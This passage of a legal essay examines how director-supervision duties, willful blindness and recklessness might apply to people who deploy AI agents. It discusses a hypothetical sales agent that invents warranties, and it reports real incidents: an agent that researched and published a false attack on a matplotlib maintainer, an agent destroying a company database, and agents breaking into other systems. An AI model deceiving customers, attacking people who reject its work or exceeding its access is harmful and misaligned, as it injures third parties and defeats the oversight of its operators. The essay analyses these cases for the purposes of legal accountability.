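Mrs Pritchard never decided to delegate anything. Most directors properly delegate some of their work, and English judges have had to say what duty they still have afterwards. Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid losses of more than £800 million. Leeson had reported large profits and also ran the office that recorded his trades. The government applied to ban several of the bank's executives from serving as directors.

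In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1998), Mr Justice Jonathan Parker held that directors must stay informed enough about the business to do their job. They may delegate tasks and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise the work. How much supervision they owe depends on the facts, including the director's own role. The judge disqualified three executives for between four and six years. Disqualification protects the public from a repeat by barring a person from running companies, but it does not compensate the victims.

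The best-known English nominee was Philip Croshaw, who lived on Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 residents. *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reported that by January 1999, 3,378 companies were paying him between £50 and £400 each for the use of his name. One of them, a car hire firm called Oldham Vehicle Contracts, had failed with debts of £570,000. The Irish Times' *Residents are tops in Sark Lark money spinner* reported the government's allegation that Croshaw was a front for the real director, who was already disqualified. Croshaw offered no defence in the case, *Official Receiver v Vass* (named after another defendant), and the High Court in Manchester disqualified him while he held posts in 1,312 other UK companies. Mr Justice Blackburne said that the court would not tolerate someone who took on so many directorships and "then totally abrogates responsibility".

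In a case like Croshaw's, the number of companies is itself evidence that the director did not intend to supervise them, because nobody can follow the affairs of 1,313 companies. The same inference could apply to a deployer who starts more agents than anyone could watch.

ICIJ found that the islanders moved to places such as Cyprus, Dubai and Nevis and carried on after the ruling, which the government had called a "fatal blow" to the trade. Eight people linked to one agency had held 3,613 UK directorships between them. The trade also continues in Britain. The Insolvency Service's *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* describes Neville Taylor, who received £266,914 to become sole director of failing companies and made little or no attempt to secure their records. More than £7.6 million in assets was missing from twelve of the companies. Taylor's ban began in January 2025.

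Singapore goes further and makes it a crime for a director to fail to use reasonable diligence, punishable by up to a year in prison. In *Abdul Ghani bin Tahir v Public Prosecutor* (2017), the High Court upheld the conviction and prison sentence of an accountant who served as the resident director of a company that a foreign director had used to move the proceeds of fraud. He had left her to run it unsupervised. Criminal liability for officers has its own rules, but this case shows that a court can convict a nominee director for failing to supervise, even if the nominee took no part in the fraud.

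### When neglect has to be willful

The duty to supervise has much less force if a company can excuse its directors from the consequences of breaking it. The Weavering Macro Fund was a Cayman Islands investment fund that Magnus Peterson managed from London. Its only directors, both unpaid, were his younger brother, Stefan Peterson, and their stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, who was about 79 when he took the post. To hide trading losses, Magnus Peterson added interest-rate contracts to the fund's books that were worth more than $600 million on paper. The other party was a company with almost no assets, and Ekstrom was also one of its directors.

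The fund's administrator sent the directors a report of five to seven pages every quarter, with a list of the investments. Ekstrom said he had not read all of it and, having no experience of such papers, "didn't pay any attention". In *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2011), the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands found that both men had signed whatever Magnus Peterson put in front of them. It held that they should have discovered who the other party was by early November 2008, and that the fund would then have stopped paying departing investors at inflated prices. It gave judgment against each of them for $111 million.

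The fund's constitution, however, excused directors from liability unless they were guilty of "wilful neglect or default". The trial judge reasoned that the two directors must have neglected their duty to supervise intentionally, because they knew they had it and did nothing for almost six years. The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal (2015) set the award aside, holding that neglect is willful only if a director at least suspects that he may be breaching his duty and consciously carries on. Both men had testified that they thought they were doing what the job required, and the fund's lawyers had not challenged that testimony.

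The liquidators argued that this rule is harder on a director who wonders whether he is doing enough than on one who never thinks about it. The judges replied that any other reading would deprive the word "wilful" of its full meaning. The judges were probably right about the clause, but the liquidators had found a real defect in clauses of this kind, which best protect the least attentive directors. In England, Parliament had already made such clauses void after a similar one protected the directors of a failed insurance company in 1925, and they are still void.

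Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Shareholders who sue over poor supervision therefore usually have to prove bad faith. Under *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), they can do so by showing that the directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting and control, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) describes this threshold as high enough to insulate almost everyone else.

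In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had not reported suspicious transactions, but the claim failed because the board had a reasonable system for catching them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), listeria in Blue Bell ice cream had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, which is central to an ice cream maker's business. Petrin thinks these cases may make claims easier where AI is central to a company's business, although no Delaware court has tested the point.

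In practice, this has a fairly modest effect on boards that deploy agents. A board risks liability if it receives no reports at all about agents on which the business depends, but it is mostly safe if it gets a monthly report and reads it badly. It is at risk again if the report contains a clear warning, such as a run of complaints about invented warranties, and the directors knowingly do nothing.

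### The person behind the front

The person who actually makes the decisions can be held responsible along with the nominee. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person on whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to act. Professional advisers are exempt. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that the instructions need not cover everything the company does, and that what someone calls advice can count. A shadow director owes the company the same general duties as an appointed one, as far as those duties can apply.

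A second rule covers de facto directors, who openly do a director's work without a valid appointment. According to the New Law Journal's note on *Re Mumtaz Properties* (2011), people who exercise the powers of the office must accept its responsibilities.

Owners who appoint a replacement director to avoid responsibility can still be held responsible under these rules. The Insolvency Service's *Spain-based director of Preston company brought to book in the UK* (2013) concerns David Topping, who resigned from the board of a furniture company and transferred the shares to his own company in Cyprus. A man from Malta then became director. Investigators found detailed evidence that Topping still controlled the business through others, and he was banned for eight years.

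Both rules depend on what the person behind the front does. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Hall and Nuttall* (2006), a failed company called Mercury had another company, LDL, as its director, and Nuttall had absolute control of LDL. The judge held that Nuttall had no duty to see that Mercury kept proper books, because neither he nor LDL had ever acted as a director of Mercury, and both had positively declined to. LDL had that duty because it held the office. According to Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall*, the judge suggested that the government could ask a court to wind up a company that collects directorships in this way.

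A man named Holland escaped liability even though he had been active. He was a director of a company that was the sole director of 42 others, which paid unlawful dividends. According to the New Law Journal's *Company law* (2009), the Court of Appeal considered whether he had himself assumed the status and function of a director of those 42 companies. It found that he hadn't, since he had acted only as a director of the company in between, and in 2010 the UK Supreme Court agreed by three votes to two.

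Nuttall and Holland are difficult precedents for anyone who hopes to hold a human liable by treating an AI agent as a front, because in both cases an artificial person shielded the human in control. Parliament has since limited the arrangement by requiring every UK company to have at least one human director.

### The deployer as figurehead

An owner who lets an agent make the decisions looks much like Mrs Pritchard. The agent sells in the firm's name, from the firm's accounts, while the owner attends to other things. A director's duty would require the owner to learn roughly what the agent can do, look regularly at what it has done, and act on warnings. The owner would not have to read every message, just as a director need not inspect the daily business, so the owner would keep most of the labour saving.

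Such a duty would catch harms like the false warranties. They went on for months, and the owner knew which warranties the firm really gave, so reading a few dozen conversations a week would probably have exposed the problem, as reading four sheets of accounts would have exposed the Pritchard brothers. Causation would also be easier to prove, because an owner who finds invented warranties can switch the agent off, whereas Mrs Pritchard's estate could at least argue that her sons would have ignored her.

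Regular review does little to prevent a single fast act. Reading the PocketOS agent's output every week would not have saved the company's database. The deployer in such a case resembles directors whose companies lost money in one unexpected payment. A claimant would have to rely on how the agent was set up, and ordinary negligence law offers more guidance on that than the director cases do.

Leeson recorded the results of his own trades at Barings, and a deployer who relies on an agent's summary of its own work runs much the same risk. The New Jersey statute in Mrs Pritchard's case protected directors who relied in good faith on accounts and reports from accountants and responsible officers, and other company statutes have similar provisions. Petrin points out that these provisions do not extend to AI tools. A director who relied on an agent's own assurance that sales had gone well would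 have to defend that reliance as reasonable without the statute's protection.

The largest difference is that a deployer accepts no office. A director consents to an appointment, appears on a public register, and takes on duties that statute and a century of cases have defined, while a deployer just types a goal and clicks a button. Negligence law already requires the deployer to take reasonable care, but judges have rarely had to say what a careful deployer reads, or how often. They could borrow from the director cases, which vary the duty with the business. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held Mrs Pritchard to something close to a bank director's standard because her company held other people's money. On the same approach, a firm whose agent handles customers' savings would owe much closer supervision than a person whose agent buys groceries.

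The camera buyers would face another obstacle because directors owe their duties mainly to the company. Mrs Pritchard's duty extended to the clients only because the firm held their money in trust. The court said that a director's duty normally does not extend to outsiders, and buyers who paid too much for a camera are ordinary outsiders.

Some deployers are already figureheads in the full legal sense, however, which gives buyers an indirect route that needs no analogy. If the camera firm is a company, its owner is probably also its director and may breach a duty to the company by leaving a sales agent unsupervised. The company won't sue while the owner controls it. Once it is insolvent, a liquidator or trustee takes over and can bring the claim for the benefit of creditors, which is how both the Pritchard and the Weavering cases reached court. Those creditors would include buyers with unpaid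 claims against the firm. This route is slow, and it isn't available if the owner trades without a company.

### The agent as a front

The analogy can also run the other way, with the human making the decisions and the agent acting as the nominee. Suppose the camera firm's owner instructs the agent to hint at warranties that don't exist, then tells the buyers that it acted on its own. A court would hardly need the shadow director rule to hold the owner responsible, since using a tool to tell a lie is still lying. But the shadow director cases do show how to prove who is in charge. Investigators collect evidence of instructions and of how regularly the appointed directors followed them. If someone has kept an agent's standing instructions and settings, they are better evidence than most shadow directors leave behind.

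Tracing orders back to the owner doesn't work when the agent improvises. A nominee who signs what the owner sends is following the owner's orders. But when the agent invented a year's warranty to sell cameras, the owner was directing the business only in general, and nobody had told the agent to make that false promise.

A harder version is an owner who notices that sales have risen since the agent began mentioning warranties, and leaves it alone. This owner has complete power over the agent and uses none of it, which is roughly what Nuttall did with LDL. The director cases turn out to have a hole here. The nominee rule catches people who hold an office and do nothing, and the shadow director rule catches people who hold no office and give orders. A deployer whose agent improvises holds no office and gave no relevant order, so neither rule applies as it stands. (An owner who noticed the false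 warranties has other problems, because knowledge counts against them under several other rules.)

A legislature could close the gap by attaching a duty of supervision to the role of deployer, as company law does to the office of director. The argument for doing so is that deployers, like directors, choose their role, and they usually profit more from it than nominees do. Croshaw, for example, charged as little as £50 a company. The main argument against it is that the duty would also cover shoppers who send an AI assistant to Amazon, few of whom could supervise it as a director supervises a business. Varying the duty with the stakes would answer much of this objection, but would make the law somewhat less certain.

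### The human who approves everything

Suppose the camera firm's owner turns approvals back on and gives the job to a junior employee, whose title is "human in the loop". The agent produces 3,000 messages in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than ten seconds for each, and after the first week the employee approves them all unread. When a false warranty goes out, the owner can say that the firm had human oversight and that the human failed.

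In a civil claim, this defence may leave the firm worse off. An employee, unlike software, can commit a wrong for which the firm is vicariously liable. If the employee owed the buyers a duty of care and was careless in approving messages unread, the firm is liable for that carelessness, however well it chose and trained the employee. Fraud would still be harder to prove, because the employee never read the messages.

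The employee may not personally deserve the blame, although the director cases alone seem to suggest otherwise. Mrs Pritchard's ignorance was no defence, and in a 2026 case against the managers of a casino company, *ASIC v Bekier*, an Australian judge remarked that directors cannot rely on being unable to cope with the volume of information they receive. But as Petrin reports, the judge also had in mind that boards can control what information comes to them. A director who receives too much can ask for a shorter report, call in an expert or slow the business down. The employee can do none of these things, so the reason for rejecting this excuse from a director is a reason to accept it from the employee.

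The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the criticism fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the command to close, but the valve was stuck open.

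A later accident fits the description closely. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its drivers. Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The company quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging it. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

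An overseer can be at fault despite Elish's objection. Vasquez had only one car to watch and was not watching it, whereas the camera firm's employee had ten seconds for each of 3,000 messages. The employee could still have told the owner that nobody could read messages at that speed. Directors who discover wrongdoing must object to it and, if that fails, resign. It seems fair to expect an employee at least to speak up, though losing a job is usually worse than losing a board seat.

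Mrs Pritchard was not quite a crumple zone, although she was an ill widow who paid for her sons' theft. She owned 48 per cent of the company and was the only director besides her sons, so she had the standing to stop them, and the judges based her liability on that power. The trustees also pursued the sons separately, so her liability did not replace theirs.

The same reasoning applies to the owner, who under the Barings principles could delegate the approvals but still had to supervise how the employee carried them out. The owner could easily have found that the employee approved every message, in less than ten seconds each, which should alarm anyone. The owner also made it impossible for the employee to read the messages, by setting their number and hiring only one reviewer, and could have told the agent to hold back only those that mention a warranty or a repair. A junior employee with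 those powers would deserve to share the blame, but one without them is closer to the nominee who signs what arrives.

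## Willful blindness: choosing not to know

Lillian Pritchard's estate had to pay although nobody proved what she knew, because a director has a duty to find out. A deployer does not hold that office, and many criminal statutes punish only people who acted "knowingly". Actual knowledge seems hard to prove against the camera firm's owner, who kept no records and read no messages. But under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

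Judges developed the willful blindness doctrine for people who carried, sold or copied things that already existed. It works well against a deployer who suspects that an agent is lying and makes sure not to find out, but much less well against one who only expects the agent to do something wrong eventually, which is probably the more common state of mind.

### A car from Tijuana and a copied fryer

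A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell and a friend marijuana, then $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell took the job. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he saw an odd empty space but did not investigate it. At the border, customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

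The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Jewell testified that he had not known the drugs were there. The trial judge told the jurors that they could still convict him if his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. They convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things without being certain of them. The judges also feared that drug traffickers would exploit any rule that required certainty, since many couriers could truthfully say that they had never seen the load.

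The two reasons don't fit together very well, because the claim that Jewell was merely as bad as someone who knew implies that he did not know, while the claim that knowing requires less than certainty implies that he may have known. The Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that many American states have borrowed from, takes the second view. Under its section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability" that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." He does not need to have avoided learning the truth.

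The US Supreme Court set the present federal test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, using one it bought in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy, and his search missed SEB's patent. SEB sued under a provision that the court read as requiring knowledge of the infringement.

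The majority held that a willfully blind defendant must subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because indifference involves no effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. Its president held several US patents, and the majority could think of no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except to be able to claim plausible deniability later.

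English judges were using a similar idea by about 1860, and now often call it blind-eye knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. In *The Star Sea* (2001), insurers refused to pay for a ship damaged by fire, arguing that its owners had knowingly sent it to sea in an unfit state. Lord Scott said that blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts", and a deliberate decision to avoid confirming it. The insurers lost because they could not prove this.

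The English version is wider in one respect. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom the Ninth Circuit quoted, wrote that the law treats a person as knowing something if he suspects it and deliberately omits to ask because he wishes to remain ignorant. On that wording, deciding not to ask is enough. *Global-Tech* refers to deliberate actions and "active efforts", and it is debatable whether Jewell, who simply left the empty space alone, made any.

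### Why avoidance might count as knowledge

Anthony Kennedy dissented in both American cases, in 1976 as an appeals judge and in 2011 as a Supreme Court justice. His main objection was that when a legislature has written "knowingly", judges should not add another state of mind because they think it is equally bad.

Kennedy also doubted that willful blindness is as bad as knowledge. In *Global-Tech* he compared a lawyer who knowingly presents a client's perjury with one who avoids learning that the client is lying. Many people would judge the second lawyer less harshly, and defence lawyers may have good reasons for not asking. Kennedy cited *Crime and Culpability* (2009), in which Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan warn against distorting cases of willful blindness into cases of knowledge. Critics of this kind think a willfully blind person sees a serious risk and goes ahead, which is already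 called recklessness in criminal law.

Alexander Sarch, a philosopher of law, defends part of the doctrine in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He accepts that willfully blind people lack knowledge, and that some of them are less culpable than people who know. But he argues that, besides taking a risk, they breached a duty to inform themselves before doing something that might harm others. When that breach is serious enough, the two wrongs together can make them as culpable as someone who knew, and the law may then treat them as if they had known.

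Sarch's argument distinguishes between deployers whom the critics would treat alike because their theory considers only the risk. Two owners might both suspect that their agents are inventing warranties, and both stop recording conversations. The first does it so that nobody can check the complaints, while the second does it on a lawyer's advice, because the conversations contain personal information that the firm has no right to keep. The second owner should have found some other way to check, such as asking a few buyers what the agent had told them, but has done something less bad than the first.

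American courts give less weight to the defendant's reason for not looking. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, the defendant must have been aware of a high probability that the fact in question was true and have deliberately avoided learning the truth. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant was trying to obtain a defence. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), however, the same court said that a trial judge could tell jurors to consider whether a driver had failed to investigate because she thought it unsafe. An owner who had a pressing reason not to look may therefore get some help, at the judge's discretion, but one who muted an alert because it was annoying probably won't. The rule seems to cover some cases that Sarch's justification for it doesn't, at least where the duty to look was slight.

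### What the resale owner believed

The test depends on what the defendant actually believed. In *Jewell*, Kennedy gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. Even if the child firmly decides not to find out what is inside until he gets home, he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

An owner who switches approvals off on the first day to save time is in roughly the child's position. The owner has chosen not to check the agent's actions but has no particular reason to suspect a problem. The same goes for an owner who never tested the agent, because nobody can believe something is highly probable without having thought of it.

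Now suppose that three buyers email to ask about a one-year warranty, which the firm has never offered. The owner reads the emails and can think of no source for the idea except the agent. From then on, the owner probably does believe that the agent is making false promises. If the owner then sets up a filter that deletes any email containing the word "warranty", a jury could find both parts of the test satisfied.

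Some owners would escape a finding of willful blindness through the exception for actual belief. An owner who thinks that last week's software update fixed the problem is not willfully blind, even with little reason to think so. The Ninth Circuit's instruction forbids jurors to find knowledge where the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". This limit matters in cases about AI agents because many people trust their software too much, and the exception gives the most trusting owners the strongest defence. But jurors need not accept the owner's word. They can compare the dates of the complaints with the dates the owner changed the settings.

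### Avoiding, not looking and not understanding

If the camera firm's owner had the necessary belief, turning off the conversation records the day after the first complaint, muting an alert, or telling staff not to open the log would plainly count as deliberate avoidance. A check designed to find nothing would also count. Pentalpha hired a lawyer but withheld the fact that would have helped him most. An owner who pays a consultant to test the agent without mentioning the complaints is doing much the same thing.

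Willful blindness requires more than a failure to investigate. Under the standard jury instruction of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, jurors may not find knowledge merely because the defendant "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". The court quotes the instruction in full in *United States v. David Pierotti*. In *U.S. v. Macias* (2015), according to the Illinois State Bar Association, Macias had transported money that turned out to be drug proceeds. The same court ordered a new trial because nothing showed that he had taken steps to avoid confirming where the money came from.

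The distinction is harder to apply to people who run a business. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Mikaitis* describes a doctor at a clinic where non-physician staff dispensed drugs without a physician's review. He came in once a week, reviewed a handful of files, and stayed away from the front desk and the records storage area. The court held that this was evidence of deliberate avoidance. Law.co summarises a later appeal by a business owner named Musselman, in which the evidence included that she did not ask obvious questions and relied on interested parties rather than independent sources. As the owner, she had a stronger obligation to ask.

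These cases suggest that the camera firm's owner could not safely avoid the records for months after receiving complaints. Asking the agent whether it had been honest would not help much, because the agent would be reporting on its own conduct. But the owner must first have suspected wrongdoing. Mikaitis and Musselman both had warning signs, while an absentee owner who received no complaints may have had none.

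The requirement of an action also means that whether a deployer is willfully blind could depend on the default settings the developer chose. If the agent software records every conversation by default, a suspicious owner has to turn recording off to stay ignorant, and doing so is evidence of willful blindness. If recording is off by default, the same owner can stay ignorant by doing nothing, and a court that takes *Global-Tech* literally might not hold the owner liable. The English wording gives a more sensible result, because it covers a suspicious owner who leaves recording off in order not to know.

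A deployer may also say that nobody can understand why an AI agent does what it does. That is often true, and someone who cannot understand something is not choosing to remain ignorant of it. In the camera case, though, the owner needs to know only that the message contains a false warranty, not which calculations produced it, and anyone who knows the firm's terms can see that by reading the message. The defence is stronger where the agent works in a field that its deployer cannot judge. A shopkeeper whose agent prepares the firm's tax return could read every line without spotting a false deduction. But a shopkeeper who suspected false deductions and chose an agent that leaves no workings in order to prevent anyone from checking them would still have deliberately avoided the truth.

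### Wrongs that have not happened yet

Jewell and Pentalpha each avoided learning a fact that already existed. The marijuana was in the car when Jewell drove it, and SEB had its patent before Pentalpha copied the fryer. When the camera agent starts work, however, it has not yet lied to anyone, so its owner has no lie to avoid discovering.

Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows an existing fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists. To cause a result knowingly, they must be aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it (section 2.02(2)(b)). According to the drafters' commentary, the willful blindness provision does not extend to results because they have not yet happened when the person acts. An owner who thinks that an agent will probably deceive some buyers, and starts it anyway, therefore does not knowingly deceive them under the Code.

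A prosecutor might reply that the agent's tendency to invent warranties already exists at launch, and that an owner who cancels a trial run for fear of what it would reveal is willfully blind to that tendency. This argument works if the charge concerns the agent's condition, as it would if a statute made it a crime to run a sales system known to be defective. But most statutes on dishonesty concern a statement, and knowing that an agent tends to invent warranties is different from knowing that it has invented one for this buyer. Similarly, someone who lends a car to a driver with a terrible record knows about the record but not about a crash that hasn't happened yet.

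After a few months of trading, the agent has already sent some false messages. An owner who deletes the complaints unread and leaves the agent running is then avoiding knowledge of past events rather than a prediction. Within each sale, too, the agent makes the false statement before the buyer pays. By the time the firm takes the payment and ships the camera, reading the conversation would show whether the agent had promised a warranty. The doctrine is therefore much more useful against a deployer who keeps an agent running than against one who starts it.

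Krook proposes avoiding the timing problem by making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. The forbidden act would be complete as soon as the user disabled the safeguard, and the user could hardly claim not to have known about that. The offence's scope would depend largely on the definition of a guardrail. If it included every optional approval setting, the offence would cover the camera firm's owner, but also a great many people whose agents never hurt anybody.

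### One false claim in a thousand conversations

Suppose the camera agent is fairly reliable, with a 0.1% chance of making a false claim in any conversation, and that a mistake in one conversation does not change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance of no false claims in *n* conversations is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Conversations | Chance of at least one false claim | Expected number of false claims | Chance in any given conversation |
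|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 | 0.1% |

An owner who knows the error rate and plans to run 5,000 conversations can be practically certain that the agent will deceive somebody. That seems to satisfy even the Penal Code's stricter standard for results. But if a prosecutor charges the owner with knowingly deceiving one particular buyer, the owner can point to the last column, because it was reasonable to believe that the agent would almost certainly tell that buyer the truth.

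In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons calls the owner's state of mind statistical knowledge. A company that builds skyscrapers may be almost sure that, over enough projects, an accident will kill one of its workers. Few people would consider the company as culpable as a foreman who sends a worker onto a platform that he knows is about to collapse. Simons argues that acting with knowledge about an individual victim is normally far more culpable than acting with statistical knowledge, which is often justified.

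If statistical knowledge counted in full, guilt would also depend on a firm's size. If the 5,000 conversations were split among a hundred small firms, each would have about a 5% chance of making a false claim, and none would know that it was going to deceive anyone. One large firm running the same software with the same care would be almost certain that it was going to deceive someone, although the buyers face the same risk in both cases. American tort law has largely rejected this approach. The third Restatement of Torts says that courts should limit intent based on substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knows that the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group within a localised area. Five thousand strangers buying cameras online would not meet either condition.

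Simons's view is a better defence for the builder than for the camera firm. Nobody knows how to put up skyscrapers without any risk to workers, but the firm's owner could have held back every message that mentions a warranty, which would have taken a few minutes a day. That makes the owner's risk hard to justify, and knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk is recklessness. Even so, believing that the agent will deceive some buyers is not the same as believing that it will deceive any particular one. Prosecutors could try to charge the whole run of sales as a single fraud, since the federal wire fraud statute punishes a scheme, but they would then have to prove an intent to defraud, which an owner who would have preferred an honest agent does not have.

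An overall error rate can hide a pattern, however. Suppose that one customer in 800 asks about a warranty, and that the agent invents a warranty in four out of five of those conversations. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but an owner who has noticed the pattern believes that the next customer who asks about a warranty will probably be told about one that doesn't exist. Errors by language models may well cluster like this, because similar questions tend to produce similar answers. An owner who then avoided the records of those conversations would be acting much more like Jewell.

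Kennedy observed in *Global-Tech* that the law often accepts probabilistic judgments as knowledge. With AI agents, the difficulty is more about which fact the deployer must think probable than about how certain the deployer must be. Every deployer has heard that language models make things up. If that were enough for the first part of the test, everyone who ran an agent without reading its output would already have met half the test for willful blindness, and Lord Scott's insistence on specific facts would have no effect. Mukherjee and Chang likewise see no evidence of willful blindness in the general instruction to their market-research system.

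The failed prosecution of FedEx suggests that a general warning may fall well short of knowledge. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts that prosecutors charged the company in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that two government agencies and Congress had warned it repeatedly. The judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Four days into the trial, the prosecutors dropped the case without explaining why. The comparison is loose, because the conspiracy charge required intent as well as knowledge. But reading three complaints about warranties puts a camera owner in a worse position than reading fifty articles about unreliable chatbots.

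### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The agent had proposed a change to matplotlib's code in response to a request that the maintainers had labelled as a good first task (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code and the maintainers keep such tasks for people who are learning.

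The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work, searched the internet for personal information and published a long post about him. The agent called him insecure and prejudiced, and said he was trying to protect "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. He later worked out from the account's activity that the post had appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which he considered good evidence that the agent was acting by itself.

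The operator came forward anonymously some days later. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator had set up a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and described the supervision as "five to ten word replies". This real deployer's defence is almost the same as the camera owner's.

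Shambaugh put the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. In either of the last two cases, a court would not need the doctrine of willful blindness, because the person responsible knew. In the first case, which he considered most likely, the question is what the operator believed before the attack appeared.

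There is little sign that the operator believed the agent would probably publish falsehoods about somebody. The agent's file of standing instructions included the lines "scientific programming God" and "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh himself found the file remarkably tame, and knew of no earlier case of an agent behaving like this. The agent was free to rewrite the file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines were added. That amounts to admitting that the operator hadn't looked, which is not enough to establish willful blindness.

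The operator's instruction "You respond, dont ask me" comes closer to deliberate avoidance, since it cut off questions from which the operator might have learned something. But the operator had also told the agent to write a public blog about its work in order to follow what it was doing, and people who want to stay ignorant do not usually ask for such reports. More suspiciously, the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. But willful blindness concerns what defendants keep from themselves, not from others, so at most a jury might take the switching as a hint that the operator expected trouble.

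The case against the operator is stronger after the attack was published. The agent reported that its comment linking to the attack had drawn negative feedback, and the operator replied that it "should act more professional". By then a specific attack already existed, and the operator could have read it by opening the link. The agent ran for six more days, and the operator has not explained why. Anyone who received that report and chose not to open the link could plausibly be called willfully blind, at least if they guessed what they would find.

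It is less clear what wrong the operator would then have committed knowingly. Shambaugh found no further attacks, and American law generally treats a web page as published once, on the day it goes up. But the attack stayed online after the agent apologised for it, and an old rule in the Restatement of Torts makes people liable if they intentionally and unreasonably fail to remove a defamatory notice that they know is on their property. The rule was made for notices on walls, and a court might not extend it to a blog. If it did, the operator's knowledge during those six days would matter a great deal. If it did not, willful blindness would add nothing to the claim in most American states, where a private person suing for defamation has to prove only negligence about the truth.

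The only evidence of what the operator believed is the operator's own account. In Shambaugh's reproduction of it, one line reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not". The messages between the operator and the agent, if they still exist, would show whether the operator told the agent what to say. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's identity but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

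## Reckless disregard: running an agent despite a known risk

Willful blindness is hard to apply to an owner who has just launched an agent, because the agent has not lied to anyone yet. Recklessness avoids this difficulty because it means going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk, and the risk exists before any harm happens. If the camera firm's owner watches the agent invent warranties in a trial run and then lets it write to customers, the owner is aware of the risk on launch day.

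Recklessness is probably the mental element in criminal law that best fits careless deployers. But it usually does not cover people who never thought about the risk, and it is not enough where a statute requires intent. Both limits matter for the events of mid-2026, when agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

### Awareness of the risk

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that an element of the offence exists or will result from his conduct. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his position. A prosecutor has to prove all of this, including that the defendant was aware of the risk. When a criminal statute doesn't mention a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

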